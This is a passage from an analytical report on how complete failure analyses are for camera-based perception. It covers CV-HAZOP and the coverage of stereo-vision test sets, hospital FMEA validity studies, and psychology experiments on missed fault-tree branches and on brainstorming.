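| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard | On the truck's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes the mirrored scene for real | The movers' mirror |
| Light source, intensity | More | The source shines more strongly than expected | Lit objects are overexposed | A man in a white coat under a floodlight |
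| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | The algorithm cannot match points between two pictures | The blank side of a white van |
| Camera optics, aperture | Where else | Reflections between the lenses project the outline of the aperture | The algorithm mistakes the projection for an object | A bright disc that seems to hover over the road at sunset |

The list can also help with failures that no discussion would predict, such as a detector's dependence on the shadows at people's feet. An early entry in the published list, *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, combines "more" with the number of light sources. The scene then has too few shadows, which can confuse algorithms that use them. This entry gives the team a reason to photograph people under several lamps at once, and those pictures might well expose the problem, even though the entry can't tell the team that its own detector uses shadows.

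Other combinations produce little. "Faster", applied to the position of a light source, led the analysts to relativistic effects and the Doppler shift. The physics is correct, but the truck moves too slowly for these effects to visibly change the colour of a street lamp. Among the first 131 entries, all about light sources, five have the word "MISSING" where the meaning should be, and many others only refer to another entry. One of the blanks is for light sources at regularly spaced positions. A row of street lamps would fit there, and the same idea appears elsewhere, under the number of light sources. The overlap between parameters makes the work tedious, but it gives the analysts a second chance to find an idea they missed.

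Zendel and colleagues report that nine experts took part over a year. At least three of the four authors covered each location. The contributors worked through the combinations separately and then compared their results. A combination counted as meaningful if any one of them had found an interpretation. They produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations, because one combination can have several meanings. The 2015 paper does not give the overlap between the contributors' lists, which could have helped statisticians estimate how many items everyone missed.

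### Stereo vision as a test case

The team tried the list on stereo vision, which measures distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, as a finger does when someone looks at it with one eye and then the other. The algorithm finds the same point in both pictures, measures the shift in pixels and calculates the distance. On a blank wall it has nothing to match because every point looks like its neighbours. On a railing it may match a bar in one picture with a different bar in the other.

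Six vision experts went through all 947 entries. They judged 552 inapplicable to stereo vision and 289 relevant. For the other 106, they could not tell from existing pictures alone whether the hazard was present. They then looked for each relevant hazard in three public test collections. The two Middlebury collections show indoor scenes, and KITTI shows street scenes recorded from a car.

| Collection | Picture pairs | Pairs with a marked hazard | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
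|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 | 26% |

Even if no hazard occurred in more than one collection, the three together would contain only 167. At least 122 relevant hazards were therefore in none of the collections that researchers were using to rank their algorithms. Most of the hazards the experts did find in the collections involved too much or too little light, a lack of texture, or one object hiding part of another. The collections lacked many effects of the medium and the sensor, and many caused by interactions between light sources.

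This is probably the study's most practical result, because a missing entry describes a picture that somebody can take. If a truck company finds that its test data contain no large mirrors, it can borrow one and take the pictures in its yard in an afternoon.

### Errors inside and outside the marked areas

To check that the listed hazards really are difficult for algorithms, the annotators outlined an example of each one they found. The researchers then ran six stereo algorithms on the pictures and counted a pixel as wrong if its estimated shift was missing or off by more than two pixels.

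A higher error rate inside the outlines would not have shown that the hazards were the cause, because the pictures with hazards might be harder everywhere, or small areas might give odd results. Zendel and colleagues therefore calculated the error rate for four areas: the exact outline, a box at the same place, a box of the same size at a random place, and the whole picture apart from a strip at the left edge. If small size were the cause, the random boxes would also have had high error rates, but their rates were close to that of the whole picture. The boxes around the hazards had rates close to those of the outlines, and the exact outlines usually had the highest rate.

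The next table gives the error rate inside the outlines divided by the rate over the whole picture. A value of 1.61 means that if the algorithm gets 10 percent of all pixels wrong, it gets about 16 percent wrong where an annotator has marked a hazard.

| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| SGBM | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
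| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| SCAA | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

All eighteen values are above 1. A longer version of the study, which Zendel reprinted in his thesis, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), used 100 random boxes per hazard instead of one and added a significance test. Across all the algorithms, the marked areas were clearly harder than the random boxes and the whole pictures. For SCAA alone, the marked areas were also harder, but the difference was not significant at the usual five percent level.

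The lowest and the highest ratio both come from KITTI, whose results are the least reliable. Scoring an algorithm requires the true distance of each pixel, which was measured with a laser scanner for KITTI. Many of the hazards, such as reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials, disturb a laser scanner too. KITTI has a true distance for 45.7 percent of all pixels but for only 37.4 percent of those inside the outlines, where the test most needs the data. The Middlebury collections have one for more than 90 percent in both cases. If the truck's designers rely on lidar to catch the camera's mistakes, they should check whether the movers' mirror causes errors in both.

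The study's error counts also combine missing distances with wrong ones. Three of the six algorithms discard matches in areas with too little texture, so some of their errors on a blank wall are missing values. The difference matters because a truck can slow down when it has no distance for part of the picture, whereas a wrong distance gives it no reason to.

The ratios are also probably somewhat off, because of two biases that work in opposite directions. The annotators had to mark each hazard only once per collection, so the rest of the pictures contain plenty of unmarked glare and blank walls, which raises the overall error rate and makes the ratio too small. But an annotator who needs one example of glare will probably choose a striking one, which makes the ratio too large.

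The experiment shows that the experts could recognize difficult areas with the list, but not that they needed it. People who work on stereo vision already know that blank walls and glare cause problems. A comparison with experts who marked difficult areas without a list would have shown what the guide words contribute. The experiment also did not test the hazards that were in none of the three collections, including many of the more imaginative ones.

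The experiment is even less informative about hazards missing from the list. Zendel and colleagues started with an entry, looked for a picture of it, and measured the errors there. To test whether the list is complete, researchers would have to collect the worst errors the algorithms make, wherever they occur, and check whether any entry describes them. If 30 of 100 bad errors matched no entry, they would have a rough idea of what the list lacks. Zendel and colleagues did not do this. They describe the checklist as "exhaustive" near the beginning of their paper, but they take a more defensible position in the conclusion, where they say that they do not consider it final and expect to add lessons from tests and from systems in use.

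The six algorithms were popular in 2015 and used mostly hand-designed matching rules. The ratios do not predict how a current learned detector would do on the same pictures.

### The weaknesses of guide words

The 884 combinations took about a year. One more guide word would add 52, and one more parameter would add 17. Guiochet calls this a combinatorial explosion and warns that it gets worse when analysts go into too much detail. The results also become questionable if the team has too many or too few guide words, or hasn't settled where the system under study ends.

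Each of the 884 combinations covers a single deviation, but accidents often happen only when two things go wrong together, such as a low sun and a dirty windscreen. The combinations can form 390,286 pairs, which would take more than 400 years to work through at the original team's speed. The guide word "as well as" covers a few of these cases because it refers to an additional element in the scene, but nobody can go through the rest.

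The outcome also depends heavily on the analysts. Someone had to think of a mirror when applying the guide word "close". Guiochet notes that analysts can interpret the same guide word differently, and that a study's success depends on their ability and on how they work together. He considers the choice of parameters particularly important because the whole study relies on it. If nobody had listed reflectance as a parameter, nobody would have applied a guide word to it, and even the most careful team would have missed the mirror.

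There is also no systematic method for adapting guide words to a new field. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018) studied a driverless vehicle that follows road workers along the hard shoulder of a German motorway to shield them from traffic. The HAZOP standard offered no guide words for an automated vehicle's tasks, so they wrote their own. For perception they chose "no", "nonexistent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small", and applied them to parameters such as an object's position, extent and speed.

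These words work well for describing wrong outputs. "Too small" suggests a box around only part of a person, and "nonexistent" suggests a box around nobody. None of them would lead a team to consider a mirror or a fence, because they describe the system's errors and not the circumstances that cause them. CV-HAZOP focuses more on those circumstances. It has no counterpart to "incapable", which Qi and colleagues introduced for data that nobody can label, because the path it follows from the lamp to the algorithm includes no annotators. Both sets of guide words have gaps because each group chose words to fit its own incomplete model of the system.

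Bagschik and colleagues also chose to describe scenes coarsely. The weather, for example, is either "valid" or "invalid". They did this partly because a very detailed scene is less probable than a general one. Under ISO 26262, a rarer scene gets a lower exposure rating, which can lead to weaker safety requirements. A team that splits "poor visibility" into forty precise situations may find that each looks too rare to address, although together they happen every week. The detail that helps people think of a hazard such as a mirror can therefore make it harder to judge how much that hazard matters.

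### The 2017 comparison

CV-HAZOP's dependence on analysts soon caused problems. Its entries were general enough to suit any vision task, and people interpreted the same entry in considerably different ways when they applied it to real pictures. In 2017, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues tried to fix this in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* with a list specific to stereo vision. They left out most hazards involving time and began with about 750 general entries. They discarded those irrelevant to stereo vision, which left 350. They then discussed these one by one, merged duplicates and agreed on a single description of what a picture must show for each entry. The final list had 117 entries.

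The new descriptions are much easier to use. For example, "Medium, less, transparency" became fog or haze that reduces visibility depending on distance from the observer. At least two people examined each collection. A hazard counted only if it affected a reasonably large part of the picture, for instance one sixty-fourth, and true distances were available there.

The new rules changed the numbers a great deal. In 2015, KITTI contained 76 of 289 relevant hazards, or 26 percent. In 2017, a larger version of KITTI contained 14 of 117, or 12 percent, although the old pictures had not changed. A coverage figure therefore depends on how finely the team divides its list of hazards and how strictly it judges each picture. Teams can use it to compare collections under the same rules, but a company should not quote it in a safety case as a measure of how much of the world its tests cover.

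Zendel and colleagues found 48 of the 117 hazards in five groups of image collections, while 50 were in none of them. The remaining 19 appear to be entries that the analysts set aside because they disagreed, true distances were missing, or the affected area was too small. Images with a hazard were again harder than average for every algorithm tested. One algorithm, MC-CNN, matched points with a trained neural network, so the pattern was not limited to algorithms with hand-written rules.

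They also published 32 examples of missing tests. Half are what they call border cases, such as a thin neon tube or uneven dirt on the two cameras, where the algorithm should still give a meaningful result. The other half are negative tests, where they expect the algorithm to fail and want it to report the failure. These include a lens with a clean crack through the middle, a cloud of pollen that hides the whole scene, and a patch of dried mud that puts part of one picture out of focus. A delivery truck could plausibly encounter any of these. The mud resembles the dirty lens in the ML FMEA's list of sensor problems, which suggests that quite different prompts can lead to the same practical concern.

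### WildDash and learned systems

For his thesis, Zendel then extended the work from stereo vision to learned models. He and his co-authors built WildDash, a collection of road scenes from around the world, to test segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a category such as road, car or person. They chose the scenes according to the hazards in them, so a developer can compare a model's score on each hazard, such as overexposure, with its average score and see which hazard lowers its performance most.

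WildDash also contains negative tests, such as a picture of an aquarium given to a model trained only on road scenes. Ordinary scoring rewards guessing, because only an answer can earn credit, but on the negative tests WildDash gives a model credit for marking its result as invalid. A truck needs this ability when it encounters something its developers never imagined, and they can test for it without having to foresee that particular thing.

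The second version, WildDash 2, has about 5,000 pictures, some twenty times as many test cases as the first. Models that also trained on it did considerably better on its test pictures and no worse on the collections they had originally trained on. Some of the improvement is to be expected, because the training and test pictures come from the same source. Zendel and his co-authors also trained prototype classifiers to search raw video for hazards. For six types of hazard, including overexposure and occlusion, the classifiers cut the work of finding suitable pictures by a factor of about ten. The types are broad, though, so a search for occlusion will not single out a person reflected in a mirror.

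Zendel puts the online checklist at 1,470 entries, compared with 947 in 2015. Some of the 523-entry difference may come from how entries are counted rather than from newly discovered hazards. In the 947-entry version, one example already has the number 1350, and the checklist also numbers its blank cells and cross-references.

CV-HAZOP defines a hazard as a loss of information, which is the main difficulty in applying it to learned detectors, and a larger list would not remove it. Suppose a woman in a wheelchair crosses an empty street at noon, in good light and clear air, and the camera lens is clean. The image contains all the information needed to see her, but the detector misses her because its training images contained hardly any wheelchairs. The closest published example is under the location "algorithm", where the parameter "models" and the guide word "part of" give "Models are incomplete",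 with missed or wrong detections as the result. That entry covers everything training can leave out, including wheelchairs, children and people bent over pallet jacks, so it is no more helpful than "improper input" on an FMEA sheet. For these cases, a team would do better to go back to the step where someone requested the training images and ask who is missing from them.

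## Tests of failure analysis in hospitals

Researchers can check whether an expert team's list of failures is complete by comparing it with a second team's list for the same task, or with a record of failures that really happened. Hospitals have used FMEA since the early 1990s, and researchers there have made both comparisons. The papers on the ML FMEA and CV-HAZOP report neither, and no comparable test of a perception team is known so far. The hospital studies are therefore the nearest available evidence on how much such a team is likely to miss.

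### How far two teams agree

In 2009, researchers at the School of Pharmacy in London had two teams analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin. Hospital staff give these antibiotics through a vein for serious infections. Too much of either can damage the kidneys, so staff measure the level in the patient's blood and adjust the dose. The researchers invited 70 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, laboratory staff and managers from two teaching hospitals in the same English trust, and 14 took part. The teams worked separately and followed the same FMEA steps. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, tabulates the results, which include these:

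| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of all risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

Each team found only about a third of the other's failure modes. They did not agree on the five most serious ones, and their average risk priority numbers were about 23 and 90, even though they had described the work in much the same way. In her thesis on these experiments, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) judged the process maps to be valid and reliable, but not the lists of failures or the scores. Two perception teams could likewise agree on every step of the pipeline and still imagine different failures.

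Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, varied the method as well as the people. They worked with a London service where pharmacists look after patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff used HFMEA, a hospital version of FMEA. Five others used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks at each step what would happen if something departed from normal practice, such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both had the same facilitators and diagram of the clinic's tasks.

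| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the session | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also in the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly in the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not in the other list | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of matches differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other listed as one. In a partial match, one list might have "unaware of patient transport needs" and the other a failure to notice any special requirement. Deciding what counts as a match takes judgement. The two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first (kappa 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement) and settled their disagreements by discussion.

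The groups also differed on serious risks. The HFMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match in the SWIFT list, and seven, including the recording of a wrong dose, had no match at all.

If a partial match counts as half, each group found about a third of the other's risks (32 and 37 percent). The antibiotic teams, which both used the same method, overlapped about as much. The comparison is rough because the two studies matched their lists differently, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from who is on each team. Potts and colleagues also used the overlap to estimate that about 190 risks existed, a calculation explained in a later section.

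### Known failures that the teams left out

Both groups at the warfarin clinic missed problems the service already knew about. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key weakness, but it hardly appears in either list. The task diagram covered only work under the clinic's direct control, so no step prompted anyone to discuss outside communication. Nobody mentioned hygiene or needle safety either, although the clinic takes blood samples.

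The HFMEA group raised the question of how well patients understand their treatment, but it did not fit the structure of the session, so they "parked" it and it never reached the final results. A fixed sequence of prompts can therefore also exclude concerns that participants have already raised. The first ML FMEA had no labelling step, which could have excluded an engineer's concern about annotators in the same way. Potts and colleagues recommend writing down whatever seems out of scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change.

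Two teams can also agree and both be wrong, so Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked the antibiotic analyses against outside evidence in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. They ran four tests, each for a different kind of validity.

Face validity means that a result looks right to a knowledgeable observer. To check this, Shebl followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories, watched nurses prepare the drugs, and drew her own flow chart. Her chart had the same main steps as the teams' charts, but theirs were more detailed.

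A result has content validity if experts judge that it covers everything it should. To test this, the researchers sent the charts and lists to the 56 people who had not joined the teams. After three weeks of reminders, three senior doctors had replied. One was satisfied, and one questioned the evidence behind the scoring scales. The third pointed out that the teams had left out important failures in checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight. The teams had therefore missed some failures, but three replies are too few to estimate how many.

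The most revealing test was of criterion validity, which is agreement with an independent measure. The hospitals' database of errors reported by staff held 22 relevant reports from three years. Thirteen were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two concerned prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein, and seven concerned omitted doses. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although they were the most frequently reported failure in the database.

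It takes no special expertise to know that staff on a busy ward can miss a dose. This was almost certainly unspoken knowledge, which a structured method should bring out most easily. In a HAZOP, someone would have had to apply the guide word "no" to the step "give the dose", and the obvious reading would have been that the dose was missed.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) reports a similar pattern in lung cancer treatment. Seven staff members at a British radiotherapy centre carried out an FMEA, but 13 of the 38 incidents that their colleagues had reported over two years did not correspond to any failure mode on their list. Six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were cases in which staff had not taken a required image. In another case, nobody had told a patient about a change in the aim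 of the treatment. The last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

Gilmore and Rowbottom report that their team mostly discussed actions that people perform wrongly and paid less attention to actions that are late or never happen. They suspect that the scoring contributed to this, because a delay often has no measurable medical consequence and so seems to have no severity to score. They suggest asking at every step what ensures that the step happens at all. For the truck, this would mean asking what happens if a camera image never arrives, or if nobody collects pictures in winter.

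The proportions in these studies are fairly close. The antibiotic teams missed 9 of 22 incidents and the lung team missed 13 of 38. Gilmore and Rowbottom also cite an earlier radiotherapy study by Yang and colleagues, whose team missed 13 of 33. As with CV-HAZOP's coverage figures, the proportion depends on how broad the entries are, so these results don't show that experts generally miss about a third of failures. The lung team, for example, had a single entry for "planner produces undeliverable plan", which covers many different mistakes.

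The records are incomplete too. Shebl and colleagues mention a study in which voluntary reports included only 1 percent of prescribing errors. Some errors are probably easier to notice and report than others, so omitted doses may not have been the most common failure on the wards, but they did happen and the teams had not listed them.

Most of the failure modes the lung team missed were minor. The team added four after reading the incident reports, with risk priority numbers from 2 to 64. This is somewhat reassuring, but none of the 38 incidents had harmed a patient, so records like these cannot show whether the team also missed something rare and serious.

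### Scores and the risk priority number

Before the lung team met, the facilitator drew up 34 failure modes and the members scored them individually. Their scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than 5 points on a ten-point scale for 17 of the failure modes, and by 7 or more for ten of those.

The team members had often imagined different versions of the same failure. One entry was a doctor outlining the tumour incorrectly. A gross mistake would be severe, but a colleague would probably notice it, while a slight mistake would do less harm and usually go unnoticed. The team scored the gross version and got a risk priority number of 120. Gilmore and Rowbottom later rescored the entry for a slight mistake and got 240.

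The members settled their differences in a two-hour meeting, where they also removed two failure modes and added four. They had been asked to think of additions beforehand, so the study does not show how many of the four came from the discussion. But without the meeting, half of the rows would have averaged opinions about different events.

The fourth test, of construct validity, examined whether the scores can legitimately be multiplied, which agreement on them doesn't establish. The scores are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but don't fix the distances between ranks. On the antibiotic teams' occurrence scale, a 5 stood for one failure every six months, an 8 for one a month, and a 9 for one every three to four days. Going from 5 to 8 makes a failure six times as frequent but raises the risk priority number by only 60 percent. Going from 8 to 9 makes it eight to ten times as frequent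 but raises the number by only 12.5 percent.

Very different risks can therefore get the same number. The worked row about half-hidden pedestrians came to 10 × 4 × 7 = 280. Suppose the truck also brakes briefly for the shadows of bridges. The team scores severity at 4 because this does little harm, occurrence at 10 because it happens on nearly every trip, and detection at 7 again because the usual tests rarely reveal it. The product is 4 × 10 × 7 = 280, so an annoying jolt ranks level with running someone over. Ten other combinations of scores also give 280.

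Improvements are just as hard to compare. Lowering occurrence by one point takes 70 off the number for the pedestrians but only 28 off the number for the shadows. Shebl and colleagues cite further objections by Bowles, who pointed out that multiplying three ten-point scores can produce only 120 different results. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900.

The risk priority number can rank a catastrophic failure low. The lung team scored treating the wrong patient at 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, because it is rare and staff check identities, which ranked it 31st out of 36. The top-ranked failure, at 5 × 8 × 10 = 400, was coaching patients' breathing when they did not need it, which makes the treated area larger than necessary. Some teams also use a cut-off. *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* further evaluated only failure modes with a number of at least 100, a rule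 that would have excluded the lung team's wrong-patient failure.

Gilmore and Rowbottom propose subtracting 1 from each score and writing the results side by side as a three-digit code. The wrong patient becomes 911, the half-hidden pedestrians 936 and the bridge shadows 396, so a reader can see at once what kind of risk each one is. The code works better as a label than as a way of deciding what to fix first, because severity always comes first in the ranking. A failure with scores of 6, 1 and 1 gets 500 and ranks above one with scores of 5, 10 and 10, which gets 499.

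### Analyses that did not take place

The lung analysis took 29.5 hours of staff time, nearly half of it the facilitator's. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite another radiotherapy team that spent 258 hours and listed 409 failure modes. Teams with less time tend to find failures they already know well. *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* reports that participants in a training course mainly captured common failures from routine practice because discussion time was limited.

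Many proposed analyses never begin. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's introduction in the children's department of a Finnish university hospital. Staff proposed 19 topics, and teams completed 8. Of the rest, seven were not completed for lack of time, three because the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary, and one because the unit was interested but found no suitable process.

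The eight teams each had three to six members, including the study's first author as leader, and most met twice. They identified 59 failure modes according to the paper's summary, although its table of scores contains only 53. They planned 52 corrective actions, but the study does not report whether anyone carried them out. Färlin-Helin and colleagues conclude that FMEA is suitable for such a department. Their results show that small teams can complete an analysis in two to four hours. The researchers did not compare the teams' lists with a second team's or with later incidents, so the results are little evidence of what the teams missed.

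### Doubts among machine-learning practitioners

People who assess machine-learning systems have similar worries about completeness. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on social and ethical risks, such as a chatbot treating people from poorer areas worse. The interviewer explained FMEA in about five minutes, using a car tyre as an example, and asked participants to walk through it for a system they had assessed before.

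The participants liked the structure and easily named failure modes, but they doubted they could list all of them, partly because the technology is so new. One research scientist asked how to find risks "that I just am currently unaware of". Another said it was hard to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which an FMEA team needs before it can go through the parts. A third said that for some risks nobody knows whether the likelihood is 10 or 90 percent, which could make the occurrence score hard to assign.

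These were first impressions from people with no background in safety engineering, and few if any of them were considering truck-mounted cameras. But one participant who divided the development pipeline into steps listed "annotation" among them, as HILLS did the same year.

Rismani and colleagues called for more empirical studies, and several of them then tried FMEA on text-to-image models in *Beyond the ML Model*. They first gathered information from 15 artists and 8 people who developed or evaluated such models. One researcher led the analysis and three co-authors commented on it, so there was no independent second list of failures to compare it with.

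### What an incomplete list is worth

An incomplete list of failures can still be useful. The Finnish team that examined the pasteurization of breast milk found five failure modes and decided to replace the glass bottles with another type, which it expected to help with four of them. In the lung clinic, the analysis highlighted that no second doctor reviewed the tumour outlines. Hospital staff also seem to value the meetings. In interviews by Shebl, Franklin and colleagues, most participants were positive about the structure and the mix of professions, though others criticized the method as subjective.

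Low agreement between teams is also less damaging than it appears, because each team can find real failures that the other missed. The two antibiotic teams found 50 failure modes each and about 83 together, so the second team added about two thirds to the first team's list. At the warfarin clinic, the SWIFT group found 61 risks and the HFMEA group found 42 that did not match any of them, for a total of 103.

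This defence works for finding failures but not for ranking them. A hospital with money for five improvements would have spent it differently depending on which antibiotic team it had asked. If a second team adds so much, a third would probably add something too. Shebl and colleagues suggest giving teams incident reports and audits, and question whether teams need to score the failures at all. Potts and colleagues recommend these methods as "one tool among many", which is also how the ML FMEA's presenters described their method.

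None of these studies measured whether patients came to less harm afterwards. Potts and colleagues say this would be the ideal test, but that it would be hard to separate the effect of the analysis from everything else that changes in a hospital.

### From wards to perception systems

The hospital results probably apply best to the parts of the pipeline that people carry out. Labelling pictures, importing recordings and updating sensor software are routine jobs with handovers and deadlines, much like prescribing and giving a drug. A team analysing these steps is likely to miss some failures that the people doing the work could have reported, and steps that nobody carries out deserve particular suspicion.

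The hospital figures are more likely to be too optimistic when applied to the scene in front of the camera and the behaviour of the trained model. The antibiotic teams were analysing work that their members did every week, and most of the failures they missed were ordinary. Nobody on a perception team has comparable experience of how a detector responds to a tall mirror or a steel loading ramp. Of the 38 hospital incidents, the closest to a detector that has learned to depend on shadows was the single unpredictable software fault.

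In other ways, the hospital tests may understate how well these methods can work. The warfarin clinic's staff had never used such methods before, and nine of the ten participants said they needed more time. Experienced safety engineers with several weeks might do considerably better, as might a group like CV-HAZOP's nine experts, who had a year. The evidence is also thin, since each of the two comparisons between lists involved only one pair of teams.

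Perception developers can also check their lists better than hospitals can. A hospital has to rely on someone noticing and reporting an error, whereas a truck company can run its detector on carefully labelled pictures and compare the people it misses with the failures its team listed.

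## Experiments on what people leave out

The hospital studies show that teams miss failures their own members could have named, but not why. Psychologists have studied parts of the problem under controlled conditions.

### A fault tree with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when part of a tree is missing. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems".

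*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprints the instructions from an experiment in which students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start and divided them among the categories in a tree of possible causes. One group saw the full tree. For two other groups, the researchers removed three of the six branches but kept "all other problems". The instructions warned participants that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

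If people notice that branches are missing from a tree, they should move those branches' share into "all other problems". Students with the full tree gave 19.5 percent to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to all other problems. Students whose tree lacked the first three should therefore have put about 46.8 percent under "all other problems", but they put 14.0 percent there.

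| Participants | Branches removed | Given to "all other problems" | Expected if they had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first shortened tree, the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent.

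The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the deletions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because with the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing share into the last category, while the students moved about a sixth. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they still did not adjust completely.

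The "expected" figures come from other participants' estimates, not repair records, so the experiment can't show how often ignition problems stop a car. A more charitable reading of the results is that students reasonably inferred that anything unlisted was minor, because the instructions described the listed categories as "major deficiencies". But a start-up could make a similar inference from the ML FMEA's pre-filled template, because it has good reason to trust the people who wrote it.

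The participants overlooked gaps even though they had both a warning and a category for whatever was missing, so adding a row called "other" to a worksheet is unlikely to keep a perception team alert to its own gaps. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely. If the same happens with worksheets, a team that forgets labelling may judge its detector safer than a more thorough team would.

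The participants were asked to estimate how much was missing, not to name it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a partial list also stops people from thinking of new items, though that seems likely.

Slovic and colleagues explain many such errors by availability, the habit of judging an event as likely when examples come easily to mind. In one of their studies, people thought accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. People tended to underestimate deaths from undramatic causes that kill one person at a time. This may partly explain why hospital teams left out missed doses. A perception team can probably recall every driverless-car crash that made the news, but an annotator repeatedly skipping a box is less likely to come to mind.

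### Waiting for a turn to speak

Group discussion is the usual way to get a longer list, but in most experiments people produced more ideas by working alone and pooling their lists. Alex Osborn, who popularized brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. A year later, Taylor, Berry and Block tested groups of four who talked together against "nominal groups" of four who worked alone. The researchers pooled the lists from each nominal group, counting duplicates once, and found that the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many ideas. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the four that found no difference all used groups of two.

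Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. One possible reason was that group members let the others do the work. To test this, the researchers led some participants in the first experiment to expect individual assessment. These participants produced more ideas, but groups of four still came up with about 32 in 15 minutes, compared with 84 for four people working alone.

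Another suspicion was that people keep quiet because they fear judgement. Students working alone on how to improve life in the suburbs had about 63 ideas each, but only 31 when they believed judges were listening behind a mirror. But when Diehl and Stroebe added an outside audience to both groups and individuals, the gap between the two did not shrink significantly.

The fourth experiment tested the effect of waiting. Students sat in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of four lights, and suggested ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. When one student spoke, a light came on in every room. In two of the conditions, students could speak only when all the lights were off, so they had to wait for others to finish. In a third, the lights still worked but the students ignored them.

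| Condition | Average number of ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, hearing one another | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for the lights, hearing nothing | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | 103 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | 106 |

Having to wait cut the number of ideas by about half, even for students who couldn't hear anyone else. Each condition had only three groups of four, so the averages are imprecise, but the difference is large and statistically clear. A shortage of time doesn't explain it, because people in the ordinary groups talked for only 73 percent of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so they stop developing new ones while they wait to share the ones they have. They also consider the possibility that people find it easy to relax while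 someone else is talking.

Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) combined the earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, and found that interacting groups did worse than people working alone in both quantity and quality. The loss was greater in larger groups and when people spoke their ideas into a recorder instead of writing them down. The result for quality depends on whether it is measured by the average idea or by the number of good ideas. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, people working alone had no better ideas on average, but they had more good ones because they had more ideas altogether.

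In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl report that even the most successful remedies only brought groups up to the level of people working alone. They think people still believe in group sessions because of an "illusion of group effectivity". Safety teams should be wary of this illusion, since a lively two-hour meeting can feel productive no matter how much it missed.

These experiments don't show that perception teams should stop meeting, because the students were more or less interchangeable. A good answer about unemployment didn't depend on one student knowing something another didn't. On a perception team, one engineer may know that the truck's camera is mounted high, and another that the training pictures lack children. Pooling their private lists won't connect the two facts unless somebody reads the lists together. Diehl and Stroebe themselves recommend that people first develop ideas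 alone and then discuss and evaluate them as a group.

### Imagining that the failure has already happened

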